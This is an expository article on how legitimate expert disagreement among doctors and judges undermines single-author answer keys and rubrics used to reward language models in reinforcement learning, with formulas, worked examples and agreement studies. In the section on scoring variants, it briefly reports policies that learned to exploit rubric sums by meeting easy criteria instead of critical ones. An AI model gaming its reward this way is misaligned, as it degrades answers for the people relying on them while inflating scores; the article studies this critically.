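# Expert disagreement as a limit on answer keys and rubrics for training AI models

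## Answer keys, rubrics and the meaning of legitimate disagreement

Large language models learn much of their professional behaviour from scores. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a set of tasks, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. In mathematics and programming, the scoring procedure is fairly easy to build because a program can compare the final result with an answer key (the answer recorded as correct) or run the code to see whether it works.

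Medicine, law, finance and research offer fewer tasks of that kind, so developers ask professionals to write an answer key or a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for a good response. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 legal and finance professionals produced 19,356 criteria for 1,100 tasks. HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations from OpenAI, has physician-written rubrics with 48,562 criteria. Both began as tests for finished models, but test rubrics can easily be used as training rewards. For example, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, trained models on 4,000 of the HealthBench conversations.

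Qualified professionals who look at the same case often reach different answers, sometimes each with good reasons. In those cases, a key written by one expert records one defensible answer and marks the others wrong. The amount of harm depends on why the experts disagree and on how training uses a key that many of them would reject.

### From a rubric to a reward

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on medical and scientific questions with a loop that is now common. The model in training, called the policy, produces 16 responses to each prompt. A second language model, called the judge or grader, marks whether each response meets each criterion. These marks are combined into one score per response, using the weight assigned to each criterion. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then shifts the policy toward the responses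 that scored above the average for their prompt. Gunjal and colleagues point out that an answer key is the simplest case of this scheme, a rubric with a single criterion of weight 1 that a response meets if it matches the recorded answer.

In the usual scoring formula each criterion *k* has a weight *w*, positive for a desirable feature and negative for an undesirable one. The mark *m* is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if it does not. The reward is

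$$R = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\sum_k w_k m_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

or, in words, the points earned divided by the maximum positive points, with any result below 0 raised to 0. Negative criteria lower the top of the fraction and leave the bottom alone.

Take an invented case. The parents of a three-year-old with a mild infection in one ear ask what to do, and a doctor writes the following rubric for the model's reply. Three sample responses receive these marks:

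| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends an antibiotic today | +7 | met | – | – |
| Recommends suitable pain relief at the right dose | +6 | met | met | – |
| Names the signs that should bring the child back | +4 | met | met | met |
| Asks about drug allergies | +3 | – | met | – |
| Advises waiting two or three days before any antibiotic | −4 | – | met | met |
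| Recommends aspirin | −8 | – | – | met |
| **Points (of 20)** | | 17 | 9 | −8 |
| **Reward** | | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0 |

Response C deserves its zero, since aspirin can trigger a rare and dangerous illness in children. Response B's score is open to dispute, because many mild ear infections at this age clear up on their own, and plenty of doctors would treat the pain and wait. If one of those doctors had written the rubric, with +7 for a waiting plan, −4 for an immediate antibiotic and everything else the same, Response A would drop to 0.30 and Response B would rise to 1.00. Both rubrics are careful, but they would push the policy in opposite directions. A response that covers everything else and never mentions antibiotics would earn 13 points, or 0.65, under either rubric, so it would score higher under the first rubric than one that honestly advises waiting.

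Researchers vary the formula in several ways. Akyürek and colleagues clip the average over all prompts instead of each response, and Ding and colleagues use the plain fraction as their reward formula, with no clipping. Gunjal and colleagues rephrase each pitfall as a virtue ("avoids misinformation") and divide by the sum of all the weights. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar change to the HealthBench rubrics and reports that scores rise across the board, because a response now earns credit for every error it avoids. With this change, responses A, B and C would score 0.91, 0.66 and 0.125. Their order stays the same, and the training signal from this prompt barely changes, because GRPO subtracts the group's average and divides by its spread, which cancels any such rescaling. Clipping does change the signal, because responses scoring −0.40 and −0.10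 both become 0 and the algorithm then treats them the same.

Other variants deal with how marks are summed. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, note that different sets of marks can add up to the same reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a more damaging effect in medical consultation. Meeting easy criteria can make up for missing a critical one, and policies learned to exploit this. They covered more points, but their answers became less appropriate than the untrained model's, as measured by physicians' criteria that training had not used. The remedy was to group criteria into dimensions that a response must satisfy jointly. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) lets the judge give half credit on fuzzy criteria. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall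 rating from 1 to 10, which produced their best results. These methods improve how marks are turned into a number, but they all take the content of the criteria as given, and in the ear-infection case the content is the problem.

It may also enter before anyone writes a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues had language models draft training rubrics of 7 to 20 items each from reference answers. These are examples of a good answer, and here they stood in for expert supervision. If a reference answer prescribes the antibiotic, a rubric that a model drafts from it will probably reward prescribing the antibiotic too.

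### Why two experts give different answers

Two doctors who differ over the child with the ear infection may do so for reasons that have little in common.

When experts disagree, one of them may have made a slip, such as misreading a child's age or confusing two drugs. An error counts as a slip if the expert withdraws the answer once a colleague points it out.

The doctors may also disagree because they lack information. If the prompt does not mention whether this is the child's first infection, or whether the family could get back to a clinic within two days, each doctor makes a different assumption. This disagreement disappears when the prompt supplies the facts. Akyürek and colleagues encouraged question writers to hint at the relevant jurisdiction, partly to make the rubrics less subjective, because a legal question that doesn't specify a country can have several correct answers. More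 detail does not always help, though. *Measuring clinical uncertainty and equipoise by applying the agreement study methodology* (Fahed, Darsaut and colleagues, 2020) advises researchers to keep case descriptions to the essentials, so that clinicians do not disagree merely because they read the file differently.

A single expert may also be inconsistent. The same doctor might prescribe on Monday and wait on Thursday, even though nothing about the patient is different. Fahed and colleagues recommend testing for this by showing clinicians the same cases again some weeks later in a different order. They report that some stroke specialists reversed their own decisions.

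The remaining kind of disagreement, between different defensible standards, is the only kind that is legitimate in the strict sense. Both doctors have the same facts, neither has made a mistake, and each would give the same answer next month. One gives more weight to a day or two of pain and the small risk of complications, the other to side effects and antibiotic resistance.

Legitimate disagreement can rest on values, as here, or on gaps in what the profession knows. Fahed and colleagues think the gaps explain most disagreement among doctors. In their view, doctors usually disagree because nobody has run the studies that would show which option is better, so the search for their individual reasons is misguided. This is also missing information, but no prompt could supply it, so for an answer key the disagreement counts as legitimate.

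The distinction matters in practice because different causes of disagreement need different fixes. Slips can be corrected, missing facts can be added to the prompt, and repeated ratings reduce inconsistency. None of these fixes removes a conflict between standards, and an author who treats such a conflict as an error will pick a side.

### Which answers count as defensible

A standard needs more than a licensed practitioner's support to be defensible. Medicine and law both had to decide which standards qualify long before anyone trained a language model, and they drew the line in somewhat different places.

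The medical version of legitimate disagreement comes from research ethics. Randomised trials assign treatments by chance, which seems wrong if the doctor entering the patients believes one treatment is better. The ethicist Benjamin Freedman answered this objection in 1987 in "Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research". As Fahed and colleagues recount, he argued that the individual investigator need not be perfectly undecided, because a trial is justified by clinical equipoise, meaning "honest disagreement among expert clinicians" about the merits of the treatments. One doctor's doubt therefore does not create equipoise, and neither does one doctor's enthusiasm for a treatment that colleagues have good grounds to reject. Freedman's phrase doesn't specify how many experts must disagree. Fahed and colleagues propose to find out by asking many clinicians to decide independently on the same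 set of patients.

When a patient sues for negligence, an English court may have to decide whether doctors can legitimately disagree about the treatment. Under the test from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if he followed a practice that "a responsible body of medical men skilled in that particular art" accepts as proper, even if another body disagrees. The test does not protect a doctor who is alone in his view, but on its own it might protect a group of doctors who share a bad habit.

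In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords considered whether it would have been negligent not to intubate a two-year-old boy who had breathing difficulties while in hospital with croup. Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that a doctor can be liable despite supporting professional opinion if the judge is not satisfied that the opinion is reasonable or responsible (the passage is reproduced in isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*). The experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a logically defensible conclusion. Judges will rarely reject expert opinion on this ground. Timms Law's *Clinical Negligence* reports that in *Bolitho* itself the judges found the defence's medical opinion logical and the doctor won.

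In the more recent case of *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the family of a man who died in 2012 argued before the UK Supreme Court that whether an alternative treatment is reasonable depends on the patient's circumstances and values, and that a doctor's view cannot settle it even if a responsible body of opinion supports that view. The court unanimously disagreed. According to Crown Office Chambers' *McCulloch* (2023), it held that *Bolam*, with the *Bolitho* limit, decides which treatments are reasonable, but that a doctor may not then tell the patient only about the one he prefers. Professional opinion also has limits in deciding what patients should be told. *Medical negligence and disclosure of alternative treatments* (2024) notes that in 2015 the court had already removed the doctor's duty to advise patients from the *Bolam* test. Our two doctors could both accept a rubric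 criterion such as "explains that waiting and an immediate antibiotic are both reasonable", though each would reject the other's +7.

American courts use a "two schools of thought" doctrine, but they disagree about how large a school has to be. In *Jones v. Chidester*, Billy Jones had suffered nerve damage after leg surgery with a tourniquet, and each side called medical experts who supported its view of the technique. Justice Papadakos (1992) wrote for the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania that a doctor has a complete defence if a "considerable number" of respected specialists in his field favour the treatment he chose. The court set no figure, but it held that the school can be less than a majority, that a "small minority" is not enough, and that the doctor must prove the school exists. Justice McDermott added in a concurring opinion that an isolated expert's belief does not count as a school.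 Papadakos notes that Arizona and Florida require only a "respectable minority".

The tests give the same result for a crank but different results for a small group of serious experts. A dozen well-regarded specialists with a reasoned case for an unusual operation might well satisfy *Bolam* and *Bolitho*, which look at the quality of an opinion. They would probably fail in Pennsylvania, where the number of experts who hold the opinion also matters. Anyone who builds an answer key also has to decide whether that number matters, and usually does so without noticing.

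A developer could fairly object that these tests, which establish only when a doctor escapes blame or a trial is ethical, set too low a bar where the evidence shows that one defensible option beats another. A model should learn the better option in those cases. The objection is much weaker where each school believes its own answer is best and nobody can yet prove either wrong. An opinion in the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's *Gala v. Hamilton* justifies the doctrine on the ground that jurors, with their limited medical knowledge, should not have to choose between two acceptable treatments. A grader model that applies one doctor's rubric makes that kind of choice each time it scores a response.

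### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict. It can mislead badly when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose two doctors review the same 100 patients and decide whether each needs admission to hospital:

| | Doctor 2: admit | Doctor 2: do not admit |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor 1: admit** | 2 | 5 |
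| **Doctor 1: do not admit** | 5 | 88 |

The two doctors agree on 90 of 100 patients, but on only 2 of the 12 patients whom at least one of them would admit. Most of the 90% agreement arises because each doctor says "do not admit" 93% of the time, so they would often agree even if they chose at random at that rate.

Kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement *p*ₒ with the agreement *p*ₑ that chance alone would produce, given how often each rater uses each verdict:

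$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The table's expected chance agreement is 0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07, or about 0.87, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a widely used convention, "substantial" agreement begins around 0.6. If the doctors had agreed on 45 admissions and 45 refusals, with the same ten disagreements, percentage agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would be 0.80.

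Kappa therefore depends on the mix of cases as well as on the raters. Fahed and colleagues allow for this by assembling a set of patients in which roughly a third clearly qualify for the treatment, a third clearly do not and a third are in the grey zone. They also suggest translating kappa into ordinary sentences about how many clinicians differed on how many patients, because clinicians learn little from the index alone.

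For scores on a scale, researchers use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in ratings that comes from a given source. Suppose several experts score a batch of responses and the total variance is 10, of which 6 comes from real differences between the responses, 1 from differences in how strict the experts are overall, and 3 from everything else. The ICC is then 0.6 for responses and 0.1 for raters. A high ICC for responses means that scores depend mostly on the response and little on which expert scored it.

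Neither statistic explains a disagreement. A kappa of 0.23 could come from carelessness, thin case notes, wavering or two coherent schools.

### Agreement on what?

A report that "experts agreed" can refer to four different things, and agreement on one is weak evidence about the others.

Experts may agree on the answer itself, such as whether to prescribe an antibiotic. Studies of clinicians usually measure this kind of agreement by giving each clinician the same case and collecting their decisions separately.

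Two doctors from opposite schools may agree on whether a response meets a criterion. They will easily agree, for example, that Response B advises waiting. Akyürek and colleagues require that a majority of readers could agree on whether a response satisfies each criterion. To measure this agreement, they had pairs of experts grade the same responses on 101 tasks, and found a kappa of 0.589. That is respectable, but it does not show whether a response should lose four points for advising the patient to wait.

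Whether a criterion is valid is a separate question. Akyürek and colleagues asked experts who had not written the tasks to agree or disagree that each criterion was well constructed, accurate and relevant. The reviewers approved 93.9% of the criteria. That figure is not comparable to the kappa of 0.589, because it is a raw percentage on a question where nearly everyone says yes. Reviewers may also accept a colleague's finished criterion as reasonable even if they would not have written it themselves.

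Finally, experts may agree on which criteria a rubric should contain and how much each should weigh. Approving criteria one at a time cannot establish this, because a reviewer who judges only the listed criteria has no way to report missing ones. To test for this agreement, someone has to ask two experts to write rubrics for the same task independently and then compare them. The two doctors in the ear-infection case would agree on four of six criteria. The two they disagree on carry 11 of the 32 points, enough to change which response wins.

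## Clinicians given the same patient

Most patients get one doctor's decision, so ordinary practice rarely shows how many other doctors would have decided differently. To find out, researchers running an agreement study give several clinicians the same cases to decide independently, then compare their answers. The author of an answer key works under similar conditions, alone and from a written case.

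### Measuring equipoise

Fahed and colleagues adapted their method from research on diagnostic tests, where investigators check whether several readers of the same scan reach the same diagnosis, but they ask for a treatment decision. The investigators choose a dilemma, review existing trials on it, and collect a set of real patient cases. They fix the options in advance, usually the two treatments a future trial would compare. Clinicians from every specialty involved then independently pick an option for each patient, and some repeat the exercise weeks later. For a yes-or-no question, Fahed and colleagues recommend at least ten clinicians and 30 to 50 patients.

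Fahed and colleagues insist on using particular patients because doctors can agree on a principle and still disagree about which patients it covers. They also tell participants that nobody can be wrong, since the study has no correct answers. The portfolio of cases does not need to resemble a normal week in the clinic. They compare it to testing a balance, which nobody would do by weighing ten objects of nearly the same weight.

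Their example is thrombectomy, in which a specialist removes a clot from a brain artery with a catheter after a stroke. Trials had shown large benefits, but mostly in favourable patients, such as those under 80 who reached hospital early. To learn what doctors did with everyone else, the researchers gave 41 cases to 60 neurologists and 26 of the specialists who perform the procedure, all from French stroke centres. Individual neurologists chose thrombectomy for between 30% and 90% of the patients, and individual specialists for between 37% and 98%.

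The clinicians differed widely in how ready they were to treat, but these totals don't measure how far they disagreed about individual patients. Two doctors who each treat 20 of the 41 patients might have no patient in common. When the researchers compared decisions patient by patient, at least a third of the clinicians disagreed with the rest in more than a third of the cases. Kappa stayed below 0.6 within each specialty and across the whole group, so differences in training don't explain the disagreement.

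For 7 of the 41 patients, at least 5 of the 20 clinicians reversed their own decision in the second round. An answer key for any of those seven would depend on which clinician wrote it and when.

### Stable habits and second thoughts

Doctors may disagree about a patient because their individual judgments are inconsistent or because they hold settled but different views. To distinguish these causes, researchers need to measure how often each doctor reaches the same judgment when given the same case again, as well as how often doctors agree with each other.

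Rousseau, Rozenberg and Ravaud (2015), in *Assessing Complex Emergency Management with Clinical Case-Vignettes*, made that comparison for severe bleeding after childbirth. They turned 66 real cases from seven maternity units around Paris into short written cases, or vignettes. Each unfolded in stages, and at each stage the doctor chose a treatment and could not go back. Thirty senior obstetricians each answered two vignettes based on cases they had managed themselves, with the identifying details changed, and two drawn at random from colleagues' cases. They did not know that any of the cases were real.

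The obstetricians' final choice of treatment matched the hospital record in 49 of 60 vignettes based on their own former cases (82%, kappa 0.75), but in only 29 of 60 based on colleagues' cases (48%, kappa 0.30). More than half of the 31 mismatches with colleagues were swaps between two procedures that spare the uterus, tamponade (pressing on the bleeding surface from inside) and embolisation (blocking the arteries that supply it). The obstetricians agreed more often on the most drastic option, choosing to remove the uterus in 8 of the 11 vignettes where a colleague had done so.

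The obstetricians are unlikely to have matched their earlier decisions by consciously recognising the cases. Rousseau and colleagues surveyed them roughly a year or more after the births, then asked each one to pick the two vignettes most like cases they had managed. Only one of the 30 picked exactly the right two, whereas guessing would produce about five. A doctor might still be influenced by a case without recognising it. Also, 20 of the 30 believed that they had changed how they managed such bleeding over the previous two years, and tamponade had in fact become much more common in France. The 82% match despite that change suggests a settled way of working.

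Some of the gap between 82% and 48% may reflect local custom more than personal judgment. An obstetrician's own cases all came from one hospital, while the colleagues' cases could come from any of the seven, and maternity units differ in their policies. The problem for an answer key is much the same either way, because an author who follows one hospital's custom will still penalise answers that follow another's.

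Breast pathology shows a different pattern. In one test, 49 American pathologists read the same 60 biopsies twice, at least nine months apart, with one slide per case. The table gives their rates of agreement for four diagnoses, from the most serious to the least:

| Diagnosis | Same pathologist, two readings | Different pathologists |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 92% | 89% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts) | 84% | 79% |
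| Atypia (unusual cells that raise the risk of later cancer) | 53% | 43% |
| Benign, without atypia | 84% | 77% |

The same pathologist repeated a diagnosis of atypia only 53% of the time, not much more than the 43% agreement between different pathologists. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from the difficulty of classifying these slides consistently, rather than from rival schools of pathology. The obstetricians, by contrast, matched their own past decisions far more often than their colleagues' decisions. Several readings of each slide would give a steadier label for atypia, but asking an obstetrician the same question repeatedly would mostly return the same preference.

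Pathologists can also be very consistent when they have a clear threshold and have practised applying it. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* (2026), pathologists on a worldwide course judged twice whether at least 1% of the tumour cells in a sample carried a protein that helps doctors choose immunotherapy. Their two verdicts matched 95.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.87, and 91.4% of the time when the threshold was 50%. Training can therefore reduce wavering, though a group that has learned one threshold will apply it consistently whether or not it is the best one.

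### Missing facts, slips and small differences

In *Impact of Next-Generation Sequencing on Surgical Decision-Making in Branch-Duct IPMN*, Remy, Albouys and colleagues (2026) studied how one extra fact changes doctors' decisions about a kind of pancreatic cyst that sometimes turns into cancer. Leaving the cyst alone risks missing the cancer, but 5% or 9% of patients die within 90 days of surgery, depending on the operation.

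The researchers began with two easy vignettes, one where guidelines clearly call for surgery and one where they clearly call for monitoring. Of the 132 French and Belgian specialists, only two contradicted the guidelines. The researchers excluded those two and gave the other 130 four harder cases. For each case, the doctors chose surgery or monitoring, then saw the result of a genetic test on the cyst fluid and chose again.

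| Location of the cyst | Chose surgery before the test | Genetic result | Chose surgery after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail of the pancreas | 60 of 130 | High-risk mutation | 123 of 130 |
| Head | 23 of 130 | No high-risk mutation | 9 of 130 |
| Uncinate process (part of the head) | 54 of 130 | High-risk mutation | 109 of 130 |
| Body | 44 of 130 | No high-risk mutation | 25 of 130 |

Before the test, two doctors picked at random would agree 56.6% of the time, and kappa was 0.044, barely above chance. After the test, they would agree 79.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.590. For the first patient, an answer key written by one of these doctors before the test would have been close to random. Published risk calculators would not have resolved the disagreement, because their estimates of this patient's risk of advanced disease ranged from 7% to 37%. Once the doctors knew about the mutation,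 95% of them chose surgery.

So most of the disagreement over this patient came from a missing fact, but a prompt can include that fact only if someone has done the test. Only 24% of the doctors had easy access to this kind of sequencing. When a prompt has no test result, the model is in the same position as the doctors before the test, and the answer key should reflect how divided they were. The vignettes also simplified the result to a clear yes or no, while real laboratory reports often fall in between.

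Some disagreement remained after the test. For the last patient, 25 doctors still wanted to operate even though the test had found no high-risk mutation. Remy and colleagues point out that the test can miss a dangerous cyst, and suggest that these doctors also weighed the patient's other warning signs and the lower risk of surgery on this part of the pancreas. This looks more like legitimate disagreement.

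Extra information doesn't always make doctors agree. Yuen, Selbi and colleagues (2018) showed four spinal surgeons at one English hospital the notes and side-view X-rays of 52 patients with back injuries (*Usefulness of antero-posterior radiograph and variability of management in non-major thoracolumbar injuries*). The surgeons gave a plan for each patient, then saw the front view too, which never changed a plan. The four never all chose the same plan for a patient, even for the seven patients who turned out to have no new fracture. Kappas between pairs of surgeons ranged from −0.084 to 0.075, about what chance alone would produce.

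Those figures are less alarming than they sound, because the surgeons were choosing among eight options that mostly concerned further scans and the timing of follow-up. A surgeon who wanted to see a patient in two weeks and one who preferred six weeks counted as disagreeing completely. Most of the patients received no active treatment in the end, so the surgeons may well have agreed on the more important point that nobody needed an operation. Yuen and colleagues blame the variation on a lack of evidence about how these injuries heal. A rubric that awarded points for a six-week appointment would turn one surgeon's habit into a standard, whereas all four surgeons might have supported a criterion about urgent surgery.

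Slips also account for some disagreement, though few studies count them. Han, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the decision quality of artificial intelligence and oncologists of different experience*, asked 27 doctors from ten Chinese hospitals about treatment after breast cancer surgery. For each of 531 women, three doctors of different seniority made four decisions, on chemotherapy, targeted drugs, radiotherapy and hormone therapy. All three agreed on 64.2% of the 2,124 decisions. Requiring all three to agree gives a lower figure than comparing doctors in pairs. If two of the three had agreed on every split decision, the average pair would have agreed about 76% of the time.

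Han and colleagues also compared each doctor's answers with the recommendations of a decision-support program and sorted the 1,265 mismatches by cause. Differences in treatment strategy explained 68%. In another 10% the doctor had misread or overlooked important information, and in the rest the doctor had misjudged whether the two answers matched. Because the study compared doctors with software, this breakdown doesn't measure exactly how often such mistakes cause two doctors to disagree, but it suggests that careful reading would remove only a small part of the disagreement.

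The doctors could revise their answers after seeing the program's report. In a matched sample of 495 mismatches, they kept their original decision only 41% of the time. Some probably weren't very sure of their first answer, and others may have deferred to the program. Either way, an answer that doctors abandon so readily is a weak basis for penalising a model.

### Diagnosis compared with treatment

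The evidence only partly supports the idea that doctors agree more about what is wrong with a patient than about what to do. When 115 American pathologists each read 60 breast biopsies, 96% of their readings of invasive cancer matched the diagnosis of a three-expert panel, but only 48% did for atypia. Before the panel met to discuss the slides, its three members all agreed on only 75% of the 240 cases.

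Agreement on other tissue diagnoses also varies widely. The review *Low‐risk prostate lesions* (2023) cites a comparison in which 23 specialists graded prostate biopsies, with pairwise kappas of 0.60 to 0.73. *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?* (2023) cites an earlier review of 12 studies on grading ductal carcinoma in situ, in which kappas ranged from 0.23 to 0.78 and were mostly below 0.60. At the low end, these diagnoses are no more reliable than the obstetricians' choices on colleagues' cases. Treatment decisions can be nearly unanimous, as they were on Remy and colleagues' two easy vignettes.

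How close a case lies to a boundary therefore seems to affect agreement at least as much as whether the question concerns diagnosis or treatment. The comparison is rough, because none of these studies put both questions to the same doctors about the same patients. The disagreements still differ in what could settle them. More slides or further stains can often confirm a suspected invasive cancer. Atypia is a stretch of a continuum between healthy tissue and cancer, and pathologists have to decide where it begins and ends. A treatment decision adds a judgment about which harms are worth risking, which closer examination of the tissue can't settle.

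### How far the numbers can be trusted

Because kappa depends on the mix of cases, higher agreement can come with a lower kappa. In *Towards a New Standard* (2025), two pathologists made 146 paired evaluations of breast tissue. They agreed 97.3% of the time on whether a specimen contained a tumour, with a kappa of 0.942. They agreed 98.6% of the time on whether a specimen was suitable for assessment, but kappa was only 0.651 because nearly every specimen was suitable.

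The same effect inflates the most striking result in the pancreatic cyst study, a rise in kappa from 0.044 to 0.590, which depends partly on the choice of two patients with a mutation and two without. Kappa is just 0.03 when calculated from the final votes on only the two patients without a mutation, even though pairs of doctors agree 78% of the time. Most doctors chose monitoring for both, and kappa is high only when votes differ between patients. The rise in plain agreement from 57% to 80% is a better guide to how much the test helped.

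The vignettes also omit the patient's preferences. The thrombectomy cases, for example, gave only age, sex, time of onset, severity of symptoms and brain images. A doctor who would normally explain both options and follow the patient's preference still has to choose one, and two such doctors may differ only because they imagine patients with different preferences. Fahed and colleagues at least let clinicians express doubt by also asking whether they would propose a trial for the patient.

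Written cases also remove time pressure. In five vignettes based on the obstetricians' own former cases, they chose to delay removing the uterus, though they had removed it immediately in real life. Rousseau and colleagues suspect that some participants chose what they knew the guidelines recommended. These differences make vignettes an imperfect guide to what clinicians do in practice. They matter less for answer keys, because the people who write them also work at a desk without a patient to question.

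Records of real decisions avoid the artificial setting, but they don't show several doctors judging the same patient. In *Inter-doctor variations in the assessment of functional incapacities by insurance physicians*, Schellart, Mulders and colleagues (2011) analysed 83,755 Dutch disability assessments made by 196 doctors. Differences between doctors accounted for about 6% of the variation in two of the three outcomes and 12% in the other, a score for how severely the person's abilities were limited. The doctors' backgrounds and opinions explained at most 1% of it.

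These small shares could understate disagreement, because they measure only differences in how strict doctors are on average. Suppose one doctor is generous toward claimants with back pain and strict toward those with depression, and another is the reverse. If the two are equally strict on average, their differences add nothing to the 6%, though they could disagree about nearly every claimant. Only a study in which both doctors assess the same people would reveal this disagreement.

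A more basic limit of agreement studies is that they don't measure whether the opinions are correct. Smith, Ashburn and colleagues (2014), in *Physician clinical management strategies and reasoning*, gave 79 doctors at a New York teaching hospital vignettes of eight common reasons for admission, such as pneumonia and heart failure. Each vignette listed possible tests, treatments and referrals, some recommended by guidelines and some not. The doctors chose the recommended options always or most of the time in 82% of their answers. For the options that were not recommended, the figure was 43% overall and 65% for acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks. Senior doctors chose options that were not recommended about as often as trainees did.

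When the doctors explained these unsupported choices, they cited evidence only 30% of the time and local practice nearly as often. Many of these habits could qualify as a school of thought under a rule that considers only how many doctors share them, though they might fail the *Bolitho* test. This difference affects how an author should interpret a split vote. The thrombectomy doctors disagreed about patients whom the main trials had mostly excluded, so neither side had strong evidence against it. If the New York doctors had split equally over a test that guidelines advise against, the vote would look the same, but an author would have good reason to accept only one side's answer.

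## Judges and peer reviewers given the same case

Researchers who study judges mostly compare them with one another, because no experiment can show that a bank robber deserved seven years in prison instead of twelve. Medicine is different in that a clinical trial may eventually show which of two treatments works better. Peer reviewers are in a similar position to judges, because they have to assess a paper or proposal years before anyone knows what it will lead to.

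### One defendant, fifty sentences

Before sentencing guidelines took effect in 1987, American federal judges could choose almost any sentence up to the legal maximum. Partridge and Eldridge (1974), in *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, tested how they used that freedom. They sent 50 judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont the files that probation officers prepare on convicted defendants, five a week for six weeks. Twenty of the files came from real and fairly ordinary cases, and every judge who sentenced a defendant worked from the same text. Four of the 20 cases show the range:

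| Offence | Most severe sentence | Middle sentence | Least severe sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion | 20 years in prison, $65,000 fine | 10 years, $50,000 fine | 3 years |
| Bank robbery | 18 years, $5,000 fine | 10 years | 5 years |
| Income tax offence | 3 years, $5,000 fine | 1 year, $5,000 fine | 3 months, $5,000 fine |
| Transporting stolen securities | 3 years | 3 years' probation | 1 year's probation |

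In the extortion case, 12 judges gave at least 15 years and another 12 gave 8 years or less, so a few eccentric judges don't explain the spread. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison at all.

Judges may decide more carefully when a real person is waiting for the result. To check this, Partridge and Eldridge looked separately at judges with more than five years' experience and at eight kinds of offence that nearly all of them saw regularly. These judges disagreed about as much as the whole group did, so the artificial setting probably exaggerated the disagreement only slightly.

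Differences between harsh and lenient judges seem to explain only part of the disagreement. Partridge and Eldridge ranked the sentences in 13 cases by severity, averaged each judge's ranks, and found only three judges who stayed near one end. Of the 29 judges whose averages fell closest to the middle, 26 had given one of the ten harshest sentences in at least one case and one of the ten mildest in another. Partridge and Eldridge thought that each judge might still be able to justify all of their own sentences, though the group would need several "different rational and consistent explanations".

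The rankings can't show whether they were right. Randomly shuffling the ranks in every case would have put about 27 judges that close to the middle. The figures are therefore consistent with both erratic and principled judges. Having judges sentence the same defendant twice might have settled the question, but none did.

### What the judges disagreed about

A national survey gives better evidence that judges follow different principles. Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, interviewed 264 federal judges and asked them to sentence 16 invented offenders. Each case gave seven facts, including the crime (bank robbery or fraud), the offender's age and any criminal record. Using answers from 208 of the judges, the researchers divided the variation in sentences into three parts:

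| Decision | Differences between cases | Overall differences between judges | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to imprison | 37% | 10% | 53% |
| Length of prison term | 45% | 21% | 34% |
| Length of supervision | 1% | 55% | 44% |
| Size of fine | 4% | 38% | 58% |

The middle column of percentages reflects differences such as one judge adding two years to every sentence, and the last column reflects differences such as one judge being tougher on fraud but milder on robbery than colleagues are. For prison terms, Clancy and colleagues traced 22.8 of the 34 points of interaction to judges weighing particular facts differently. About half of that came from the type of crime, which suggests that judges disagreed about how serious white-collar crime is compared with robbery. The remaining points include the effects of more complicated combinations of facts and any inconsistency in a judge's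 own sentencing, which can't be separated because each judge sentenced each offender only once.

The average prison term was seven years, and sentences for the same offender had a standard deviation of about four years, calculated from the sums of squares that Clancy and colleagues report.

The judges also disagreed about the purpose of a sentence. For four of the cases, each judge named the sentence's main goal. One case described a young man with a long record who was convicted of a small fraud at trial. Of the 56 judges who answered for this case, 24% mainly wanted to deter the man himself and 16% mainly wanted to punish him as he deserved. Deterring others, rehabilitating him and keeping him off the streets were each chosen by 20%.

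The judges' goals tended to match their sentences. Judges who wanted to keep an offender off the streets often gave the longest prison terms, and those who wanted to rehabilitate him often gave the shortest. This looks like legitimate disagreement, because all five goals are respectable and the facts don't determine which should come first. However, the judges named their goals after choosing their sentences, so some may have been explaining a decision they had reached in another way.

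Judges given only seven facts may have filled the gaps with different assumptions, but this is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement, since the judges in the 1974 study had full probation files and still disagreed widely. Partridge and Eldridge also gave two groups of judges ten more files, changing one fact in each file between the groups, such as whether the defendant used heroin. They concluded that settling how to treat these facts would do little to narrow the range of sentences.

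Judges also disagreed about how severe a given sentence was. When Clancy and colleagues scored sentences by how severe each judge considered them, differences in those perceptions accounted for 39% of the variation, and general harshness or leniency accounted for another 16%. Two judges may think a crime equally serious and still choose different prison terms because one considers three years harsh and the other considers it light. An answer key that records only "three years" doesn't show how serious the judge thought the crime was or how severe the judge considered the sentence.

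Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback reviewed the research on this period and found persuasive evidence that differences in sentencing philosophy were the main source of unwarranted disparity.

Disagreement can look much smaller in studies of real sentences. In *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, Anderson, Kling and Stith compared judges with similar caseloads and estimated that the average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months, in 1986–87. Under the guidelines, the gap fell to about 11%. But differences between averages can hide disagreement about individual cases, as can the figures for the Dutch disability doctors. TRAC, a research centre that collects government records, warns that summary figures on sentencing disparity depend heavily on the method and assumptions used.

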